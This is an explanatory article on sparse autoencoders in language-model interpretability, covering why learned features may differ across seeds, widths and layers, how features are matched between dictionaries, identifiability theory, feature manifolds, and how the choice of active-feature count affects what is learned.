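# Why the features that sparse autoencoders learn may fail to generalise across layers and training setups

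## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what it means for its features to generalise

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into interpretable parts called features. One feature may respond to apostrophes, another to legal citations. In 2023 and 2024, SAEs became a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. People who use SAEs want the features to be properties of the network under study. Yet two SAEs trained on the same network often learn partly different features, and researchers disagree about the cause.

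### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own result back to it. Two parts of each layer contribute to the residual stream: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream or on the output of either part.

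The individual numbers in an activation seldom have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present on any one token. If this is right, an activation is approximately a sparse sum of meaningful directions, and it may be possible to recover those directions from a large sample of activations.

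Early work on sparse autoencoders differed in what it assumed about whether networks really consist of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assumed that unknown "ground truth" directions generate the activations, and they aimed to learn a set of directions that included a close match for each one. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a network really consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

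Cunningham and colleagues, for example, found a feature that fires on some apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score for a following "s". Another feature covered apostrophes in words like "I'll", and a third covered those in words like "don't". If a second SAE, trained afresh, divides up apostrophes in the same way, the division probably reflects something in the network; otherwise, it may be an accident of one training run.

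### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take an activation x with m numbers and an SAE with n features, where n is usually several times m. The SAE computes

z = σ(Ux + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix U has one row per feature. Multiplying that row by the activation x and adding the feature's entry in b gives a raw score, which is high when x points along the row. The function σ sets most raw scores to zero. The result is the sparse code z, which gives the strength of every feature on this token. The decoder multiplies each column of D by the matching feature's strength, then adds up the results and a fixed offset c. Each column has length one and is the decoder direction of one feature. Together, the columns form the dictionary.

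In the original recipe σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores by zero and leaves positive ones alone, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, so a larger α leaves fewer features active. The columns of D need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. The loss doesn't depend on human concepts or on what the network later does with x, so any dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately with low total strength will have a low loss.

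The L1 penalty makes the strengths come out too low, a side effect that *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes as shrinkage. Suppose the activation is exactly 3 times one decoder direction, and α is 0.4. The loss at strength z is then (3 − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 2.8. In this one-feature case, the penalty lowers the strength by α/2, or to zero if the true strength is below α/2.

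Later designs change σ to avoid this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ones. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest raw scores on each token. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so k is an average per token and a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and passes a score through unchanged if it exceeds that threshold. Its training penalty depends on the number of active features, not their total strength. The table applies the four rules to invented raw scores for four features on two tokens.

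| Rule | Scores 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 become | Scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 become |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.1, 1.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 on average | 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 2.1, 1.4, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The choice of activation function matters for comparing SAEs as well as for fitting them. Under TopK and BatchTopK, whether a feature fires depends on how strongly other features activate, so two SAEs can contain the same direction but have it fire on different tokens.

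### Measuring the fit

L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measure how well an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In the table, it is 4 for ReLU, 2 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 1.5 for JumpReLU. FVU is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. Some researchers instead report explained variance, which is one minus the FVU.

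FVU and the number of active features should be read together, since an SAE can usually reach a lower FVU by using more active features. Both also depend heavily on the layer. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on DINOv2, a network that encodes images. At layer 6, SAEs with 6,144 features left 10.5% of the variance unexplained with 552 features active. At layer 11, SAEs half as wide left 4.5% unexplained with 76 active. The SAEs at the two layers had to reconstruct different activations, so these results don't show that the narrower ones were better.

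The loss increase measures how much worse the network predicts the next token when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the remaining layers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Many papers rescale the result as "loss recovered", which compares the increase with the one caused by deleting the activation. This score can make an SAE look better than it is, and it depends on how the activation is deleted. Suppose the loss is 3.0 in the original network, 3.1 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with the activation set to zero. The SAE has then recovered 98% of the loss. If replacing the activation with its mean gives a loss of only 5.0, the same SAE has recovered 95% relative to that baseline. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores based on different kinds of deletion.

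### Four changes and three tests

People who ask whether SAE features generalise may mean across random seeds, training settings or layers, or to new data or an altered model.

The most controlled test of whether features generalise across training setups is to change only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping even the order of the training data the same. Since the network and its activations are also the same, any differences between the SAEs' features must come from the SAEs' training.

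SAEs trained with different settings (dictionary width, sparsity or SAE type) will inevitably learn somewhat different features. If one dictionary has 4,096 features and the other has 16,384, at most a quarter of the larger dictionary's features can be matched one-to-one with features in the smaller. The question is whether the wider SAE keeps the narrower one's features and adds new ones, or replaces them.

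A direction that one layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so it makes sense to look for the same direction at later layers. If an SAE trained on a later layer has no matching feature, the network may have transformed the information between the two layers, or the two SAEs may have divided the same information into different features.

Researchers can test whether an SAE's features generalise to new data or an altered model without training a second SAE. They can run the existing SAE on activations from unfamiliar text or from a fine-tuned copy of the network, and check whether its features still describe those activations. They can also train a new SAE under the new conditions and compare the two dictionaries, but they then have to separate the effect of the new conditions from the effect of retraining.

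Researchers can apply three tests to any of these changes, and much confusion comes from reporting the result of one as if it were the result of another. In the direction test, they look for a feature in the other dictionary that points in nearly the same direction. In the reconstruction test, they compare how accurately the activations are reconstructed, using FVU or the increase in loss. In the effect test, they remove or strengthen a feature and check whether the network's output changes as it did before, or as it does when they edit the matching feature.

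The tests support different kinds of claims. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, with separate levels for recovering the directions themselves, substituting the reconstruction for the original activations without changing the network's behaviour, and changing behaviour by intervening on a feature. Agreement between two SAEs also doesn't show that either has recovered the true directions, if there are any, because two runs with the same loss can make the same mistake.

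### How researchers match features

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 of one SAE may correspond to feature 6,024 of another. Researchers compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product for vectors of length one. The directions (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.714) have a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. An SAE's sharing rate is the fraction of its features that have a match in the other SAE.

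A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. But the two directions are still far from identical, since projecting one onto the other keeps only 0.7² = 49% of its squared length.

There are two ways to choose the partners. Nearest-match gives each feature the closest one in the other dictionary, even if several features end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner of its own and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently. Suppose one SAE has directions at 0 and 20 degrees in a plane, and another has directions at 15 and 90 degrees. The cosines are:

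| | 15° | 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 20° | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Under nearest-match, both features of the first SAE are matched to the direction at 15 degrees, so the sharing rate is 100%. One-to-one matching allows two pairings, with total similarities of 0.97 + 0.34 = 1.31 and 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00. It selects the pairing with the higher total, so the feature at 20 degrees is not matched to its closest neighbour and fails the threshold. The sharing rate drops to 50%.

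Whether the matching is one-to-one makes little difference in trained SAEs. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching on principle, but they found nearly the same fraction of shared features either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues report an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two methods match. A stricter definition of a shared feature makes more difference. Paulo and Belrose match encoder rows and decoder directions separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings select the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

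### Why one test cannot stand in for another

SAEs can reconstruct activations well and still learn different feature directions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By loss recovered, the SAEs with 25 and 50 million tokens came very close to the reference, and the one with 5 million fell only modestly short. For BatchTopK SAEs, though, the strict sharing rate with the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. The dictionaries were still related, since even at 5 million tokens the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same partner for 67% of the features, but the partners' directions were not closely aligned. The 29% should be compared with a baseline below 100%,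 because two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds would not agree completely either.

Features with matching directions can still affect a network's output differently. Li removed a feature from an image encoder, then in a separate run removed its match, taken from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the width. Many of the pairs that failed were poor matches, but at DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 also failed.

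A formula of Li's helps to explain this. At the layer where the edit takes place, the relative error between what two matched features contribute is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their strengths rise and fall together across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favourable r, the error cannot go below 1 − (cρ)². A pair with c = 0.7 that fires in perfect proportion therefore has an error of at least 0.51, twice what Li allows at the output. To get down to 0.25 at this layer, cρ must be at least 0.87, which means an angle of 30 degrees or less. The usual threshold for calling a feature "shared" is thus too loose to support the claim that two features are interchangeable. Li's bound is itself a choice, but doubling it to 0.5 only raised the share of passes at layer 6 from 12% to 16%.

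The reverse case, in which features with different directions have the same effect, was rare. In the three main settings, no pair with either cosine at or below 0.7 passed. Replacing the missing feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE also helped little, working for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs in any setting. These results come from image encoders and SAEs with an L1 penalty, so they may not carry over to TopK SAEs trained on language models.

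### The open question

Several methods related to the SAE work with more than one activation. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, usually for an MLP, so it approximates the layer's computation instead of reconstructing a single activation. A crosscoder's features read from and write to several layers or models at once, so a direction that persists through ten layers can take up one feature instead of ten. A replacement model is a copy of the network in which trained components like these replace original ones, usually all the MLP layers. Researchers can score it by how well it preserves the network's behaviour.

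Poor choices in training SAEs can waste a lot of computing power. According to a figure that Shi and colleagues cite, training Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the computing power that went into GPT-3. It would help a great deal to know, before building a full replacement model, which width, sparsity and loss yield features that last. Nobody has a general theory of this, and the form of such a theory depends on why SAEs learn different features.

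Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that helps locate the source of the disagreement. As the data grow, an SAE trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features, apart from their order, if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, the average loss on the sample must approach the true average, training must reach an optimal solution, and the features must be identifiable, meaning that all optimal solutions contain the same directions. The same reasoning applies to two runs that differ only in seed, since the seed changes neither the objective nor the data.

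There are three possible explanations for the disagreement between runs. The first is that the features are not identifiable, because many dictionaries fit the activations about equally well and the seed or the setting determines which one is learned. The second is that a right answer exists but current losses and optimisers miss it, so a better training method would make the runs agree. The third is that the training target is wrong, because the features worth having are those that capture what the network does with an activation, and a loss that rewards only reconstruction does not select for them.

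## The view that activations do not determine a single set of features

If many dictionaries fit a network's activations equally well, two SAEs can learn different features without either being wrong, and longer training or a better optimiser would not make their features match.

### Two dictionaries for the same activation

Two different dictionaries in the plane can describe the same activation equally well. Suppose one has the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the other has c = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (0.8, −0.6), which are also perpendicular and of length one. The activation (1.4, 0.2) equals both 1.4a + 0.2b and c + d. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 reconstructs this activation with zero error using either dictionary, and its loss favours neither.

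An L1 penalty does distinguish them, because the strengths add up to 1.6 in the first description and 2.0 in the second. But the activation (1, 1) equals both a + b and 1.4c + 0.2d, and here the second description has the lower total. The table gives the total strength for both activations and adds a third dictionary made up of a and c.

| Activation | With a and b | With c and d | With a and c |
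|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.2) | 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 | 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5 |

If the two activations are equally common, the first two dictionaries tie again, and the mixed pair has a lower penalty than both. So an L1 penalty can single out a dictionary, but which one depends on which activations are common. Of these three dictionaries, the penalty would still favour a and c even if the network had built both activations from a and b.

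### Dictionaries of different widths

A wider SAE has more ways to lower the number of active features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Six features can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active. The nine-feature dictionary is sparser, although its "blue square" feature adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

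Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to explain why a wider SAE may learn combinations. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. They ran two experiments to test whether SAEs find such a set.

In the first technique, which they call stitching, they added features from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with between 768 and 98,304 features each. If the error fell, the added feature carried information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it rose, the narrower SAE already represented that information, and the added feature duplicated it.

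A feature's cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the narrower SAE was a good predictor of whether adding it would lower the error, and features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to do so. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, and adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours was only about 0.3.

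Overlapping features had to replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues alternately added new features and swapped overlapping groups, moving step by step from the SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288. The swaps lowered the average number of active features. Some features of the wider SAEs overlapped with several features of a narrower one, as expected if they were combinations of those features. The procedure also worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs, though the cosine similarity threshold that best separated new from overlapping features there was 0.4.

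For the second experiment, they trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a large one, treating each of the 49,152 directions as an activation. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them per direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. To check whether the parts made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of them and asked it to pick the original feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

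The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The language model could also have done well on the quiz if "Einstein" were a single direction that lay close to those for scientists and Germany. The stitching results are firmer, but they mostly show that narrow SAEs are incomplete. A narrower dictionary's features aren't necessarily arbitrary just because a wider one contains more. The overlap between a feature in the wider SAE and several features in the narrower one is better evidence for this view, since a dictionary of combinations and a dictionary of parts can then describe the same activations.

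Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the autoencoder width that suits their task. When they used single features to predict properties of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, the effect of width varied by dataset. They remain unsure whether canonical features exist.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

The colours and shapes in the example above were separate items, but many concepts vary continuously. For instance, a network may arrange the days of the week around a circle, so that Sunday lies next to Monday. Researchers call such a curved, low-dimensional set a manifold. A circle lies in a plane, and there is no special reason to choose one pair of directions in that plane as the features over another.

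An SAE can also cover the circle with many features, each firing on a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs, with an L1 penalty, on points from a circle. As the number of features increased from 4 to 8 to 24, the arcs became shorter and the loss fell slightly. An SAE could use dozens of features on the circle before the loss levelled off. Rotating a circle about its centre leaves it unchanged, so rotating all the feature directions together does not change the loss. Infinitely many dictionaries are therefore equally good for each number of features.

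However, a circle on its own is unlikely to produce many failed matches. If eight evenly spaced directions are rotated by half a step, each ends up 22.5 degrees from the nearest original direction, with a cosine of 0.92. With four directions, the cosine is 0.71, which is still just above the usual threshold. The rotated features would fire on different arcs from the originals, so they could still fail a stricter test based on their effects. Directions can differ more in higher dimensions. For example, a direction equally far from three perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them.

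Manifolds could also affect what a wider SAE gains from its extra features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE that assigns 100 million features to minimise its loss. In the simulated data, the most common concept was a manifold, and assigning more features to it kept reducing the loss slowly. Every other concept needed just one feature. About 97 million features went to the manifold, so the SAE discovered only 3 million concepts. It is an open question whether real SAEs behave like this. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points that varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the SAEs did not tile the manifold, and the loss levelled off early.

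In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for manifolds in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They fed it sentences in which one quantity varied, such as "They are 40 years old" with different ages. The activations for days formed a circle, those for calendar years a helix, and those for colours a curved sheet. The shapes also affected the network's output. For example, moving an activation along the temperature curve smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "hot".

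Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space containing the manifold, and the whole group is active at every point on it. In shattering, each feature fires on its own patch of the manifold and seldom fires with the others. In dilution, many redundant features fire on overlapping patches. In each case, several dictionaries can be equally good. Even under capture, one set of directions can replace another that spans the same space.

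They first tested this account on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. Each data point was the sum of points from four of 48 manifolds, which included circles, spheres and helices. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when k was near 4. With a smaller k, several unrelated manifolds shared the same features, and with a larger k the SAEs moved into dilution.

SAEs trained on Llama were in the diluted state. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and counted how many features it took to reconstruct each manifold. The reconstruction kept improving as they used more features, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had features that fired on every tenth year and others that tracked the decade.

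Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another. The decoder directions aligned only weakly, but the features' responses to points on a given manifold aligned strongly. The SAEs seem to represent the same shapes with different sets of features, which fits the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features can span reproducible subspaces. This is the most direct evidence that SAEs with different dictionaries can still capture the same structure in the network. But the SAEs differed in type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Bhalla and colleagues also chose their roughly nine concepts because they vary continuously, and nobody knows how much of an ordinary dictionary represents concepts of this kind.

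### Each SAE type suits a different geometry

The type of SAE can affect which concepts are easy to find. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can pick out a concept cleanly only if such a boundary separates the activations that contain the concept from those that don't. The same holds for JumpReLU, whose threshold moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A TopK feature fires only when its score is among the k highest, so it fires in regions shaped like pyramids, which suit concepts that differ in angle. Because k is the same for every activation, TopK works best when every concept needs about the same number of features.

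In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on concepts that don't fit their assumptions. They used a two-dimensional dataset in which each concept was a cluster of points, and the clusters lay at different distances from the origin. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature fires on every point of a cluster and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. TopK features did somewhat poorly on both.

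A second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the cluster's dimension. A k of 8 was enough for the 6-dimensional cluster but much too low for the others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated more features on the higher-dimensional clusters, and explained 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

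Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. It scored 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test. They next trained all four types of SAE on small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar. SpaDE's features matched parts of speech perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. On images from ten classes, encoded by DINOv2, SpaDE again had the most specific features, with perfect scores for a few classes such as French horns.

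These experiments show that SAE types are not interchangeable, but each activation in them belonged to only one concept's cluster, whereas SAEs are meant for activations that combine several concepts. The results also do not show that the features of any one type are arbitrary. SpaDE's success could equally encourage those who think that a better method would find the right features. Hindupur and colleagues expect SpaDE to fail when distance does not separate the concepts, and they recommend designing SAEs around what researchers know about the network's geometry.

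### How much of a dictionary is arbitrary

One example of a tie doesn't show how common ties are. Two features are enough to describe every point in a plane, so alternatives are easy to find. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an SAE often describes each activation with a few dozen features. Suppose some activations combine a with b, while others combine a with a third direction e that points out of the plane. The dictionary of c and d still works for the first group. But a equals 0.6c + 0.8d, so an activation in the second group needs three features (c, d and e) instead of two (a and e). Feature a therefore becomes harder to replace as it appears in more combinations.

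Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove roughly that if activations are sparse sums of features in sufficiently varied combinations, only one efficient dictionary exists. To test how many features recur when an SAE's width changes, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every wider SAE, using the usual cosine threshold of 0.7.

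Peng and colleagues also found cases in which a broad feature split as SAE width increased, then recovered at the largest widths. The best feature for the prefix "a" at first became less accurate, because features for longer prefixes such as "ab" replaced it in some cases, but its accuracy later recovered. The dip disappeared when they gave the narrower SAEs the same k as the widest, so the splitting may have come mainly from allowing too few active features. This could also affect the results of Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs averaged only 35 to 44 active features at every width.

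When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, they found that 94% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This is evidence against a strong version of the non-uniqueness view, at least for those SAEs, which they trained with a sparsity penalty on one layer of a small model. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the sparse codes often vary between runs even when the dictionary of feature directions is fairly stable.

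The figures from Peng and colleagues also don't cover most of a wide dictionary. About 3,000 of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE persisted, which is roughly 2% of the size of the widest dictionary, and common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. A core of common features may therefore be well determined while many of the rest are arbitrary.

### Predictions for seeds, widths and layers

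If activations do not determine a single dictionary, runs that differ only in their seed should reach about the same loss, and reducing that loss further should not make their features agree. Features without a match in the other run should form groups, each covering the same part of activation space as a group in that run. Removing a whole group should then have a more consistent effect across runs than removing a single feature. Li's results on image encoders offer little support for this, since a weighted sum of the other SAE's features rarely made up for a missing one, although Li tested single features and not groups. The worked example also suggests that SAEs with an L1 penalty should agree more often than TopK SAEs, because the penalty breaks some of the ties between dictionaries that would otherwise fit equally well.

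If this view is right, the dictionary should never converge on a fixed set of features as SAEs get wider. Wider SAEs should keep dividing manifolds more finely and adding combinations, and broad features that have split should not return. The results of Peng and colleagues count against this prediction for the embedding models they studied.

SAEs trained on different layers should disagree at least as much as SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds, even if the network passes the information on unchanged. Only disagreement beyond that baseline would be evidence about the network. SAEs with an L1 penalty could also differ if some activations become more common from one layer to the next. This can change which dictionary has the lowest penalty, as it does between the rows of the table above, even when the network still uses the same directions.

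## The view that a better training method would find the right features

Two SAEs may also learn different features because at least one of them has missed the right ones. On this view, a network's activations determine a dictionary, or at least much of one, but standard training fails to find it. Supporters have to show that data can determine a dictionary under conditions that real activations might meet, and that standard training breaks those conditions.

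### Agreement between runs

Mathematicians studied this kind of problem long before SAEs were applied to language models. In sparse coding, the dictionary D is known, and the task is to find a code z with at most k nonzero strengths that makes ‖x − Dz‖ as small as possible for a given activation x. In dictionary learning, D is unknown too. Under certain conditions on the dictionary and the data, both problems can have a single solution, apart from the order and sign of the features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello work out what those conditions would be for an SAE.

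They begin with a definition. Suppose two SAEs, each with k active features per token, learn independently from unlimited data from the same source. Call their encoders f and f′ and their dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering Π of the features, which may also flip their signs, gives

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every activation x

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

with small errors ε₁ and ε₂. The two runs must therefore agree on the sparse codes as well as on the directions. The definition makes no reference to true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, if it has any, but anyone can train twice and compare. Agreement is also a minimum requirement, because two runs that disagree can't both have found the truth.

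Two runs could learn the same dictionary and still use it differently, so the codes need a separate condition. For example, a dictionary in the plane could have four directions: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), g = (0.89, 0.45) and h = (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) equals a + b, and it also equals about 0.75g + 0.75h. An encoder with k = 2 could return either code, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries might have no active features in common on this token. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version by constructing, for any k of at least 2, a dictionary for which every encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations just as accurately with different active features. They don't show that trained SAEs learn dictionaries like these.

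### When only one code fits

The restricted isometry property rules out this kind of swap. A dictionary has the property if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with no more than a given number of nonzero strengths, where δ is below 1. In words, the reconstruction has about the same length as the list of strengths, which happens when the features in any small group are nearly perpendicular. For two features with a cosine of 0.7, the smallest possible δ is 0.7.

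The property makes codes with k active features unique if it holds for groups of 2k features. If two such codes reconstruct the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero strengths, and the dictionary maps it to zero. By the left-hand inequality, the difference must then be zero, so the codes are the same. In the four-direction example, a + b − 0.75g − 0.75h is zero even though all four strengths are nonzero, so no δ below 1 satisfies the inequality.

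Nobody can check the property directly on a real SAE, because a dictionary of 4,096 features has more than 10⁹⁶ groups of 40. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a weaker version that applies only to combinations that occur. They take two activations, pool the features active on either one, and require the inequalities to hold for that pool. For a practical measure, they take the 2k features with the largest raw scores on an activation, add up each feature's squared cosines with the others in the group, and average these sums. The average is zero if the features are all perpendicular, and 0.25 for a pair with a cosine of 0.5. They acknowledge that the weaker version's guarantee covers only the kind of data on which the SAE was checked.

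The data must also be varied enough. For every feature, two combinations must share only that feature, so no two features can always occur together. Within each combination, the strengths must vary freely enough to fill a k-dimensional volume. If the strengths of two features always rose and fell in proportion, a single direction between them would describe the data equally well.

Under these assumptions, the proof is roughly as follows. A combination of k features spans a k-dimensional subspace. If both SAEs reconstruct the activations accurately, and the strengths fill the subspace, the second SAE must have a combination that spans almost the same subspace. If two combinations share only feature i, their subspaces intersect in a line, which is the direction of i. The matching subspaces in the second SAE must also intersect in a line close to it, and that line is the direction of a feature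 in the second SAE. As the reconstruction error goes to zero, so do the differences between the two dictionaries and between their codes.

After their paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one, which can fail if an SAE uses k features in a region where the data vary in fewer than k dimensions. They regard this case as pathological, but it may be common, since Bhalla and colleagues found something similar in Llama, where SAEs used many redundant features to cover each manifold.

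The theorem also requires very accurate reconstruction. With k = 40 and perfectly perpendicular features, every reconstruction error must be below about 0.7% of a constant that measures how much the features' strengths vary, and this constant can't be much larger than the activations. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had a mean squared error of 0.148 on activations of length one, so its typical error was about 38% of the activation's length. The theorem identifies properties that ought to help different runs learn the same features, but its guarantee doesn't cover any SAE that researchers now use.

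### Too few active features

In standard training, people often choose the wrong L0, the number of features active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower one will learn the wrong features. People usually treat the choice as a matter of taste, because fewer active features make the code easier to read and more make the reconstruction better.

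A small example shows why. Suppose a and b are perpendicular true features, each with strength 1 when present, and the SAE can use only one feature per token. The table gives the squared error on each kind of token for the true dictionary and for one that replaces b with g, the direction halfway between a and b.

| Activation | Share of tokens | Error with a and b | Error with a and g |
|---|---|---|---|
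| a | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 45% | 1 | 0 |
| b | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The wrong dictionary has a ninth of the true dictionary's error, because b usually occurs together with a. If the SAE could use two features per token, the true dictionary would have no error, while the wrong one still couldn't reconstruct tokens where b occurs without a, provided feature strengths can't be negative. So a correct dictionary exists for this data, but limiting the SAE to one active feature per token gives the wrong one a lower error.

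Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. They generated data from five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and made the first feature tend to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution and mixed some of the first feature's direction into each of the other four. When they made the features tend not to occur together, the SAE mixed in the negative of that direction instead. In an SAE trained on a language model, a feature for French poetry could therefore contain a little of the negative of the Harry Potter direction.

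In a larger test with 50 true features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed up every feature. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also made mistakes but got many features right. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Most papers compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, which would lead researchers to reject the correct SAE.

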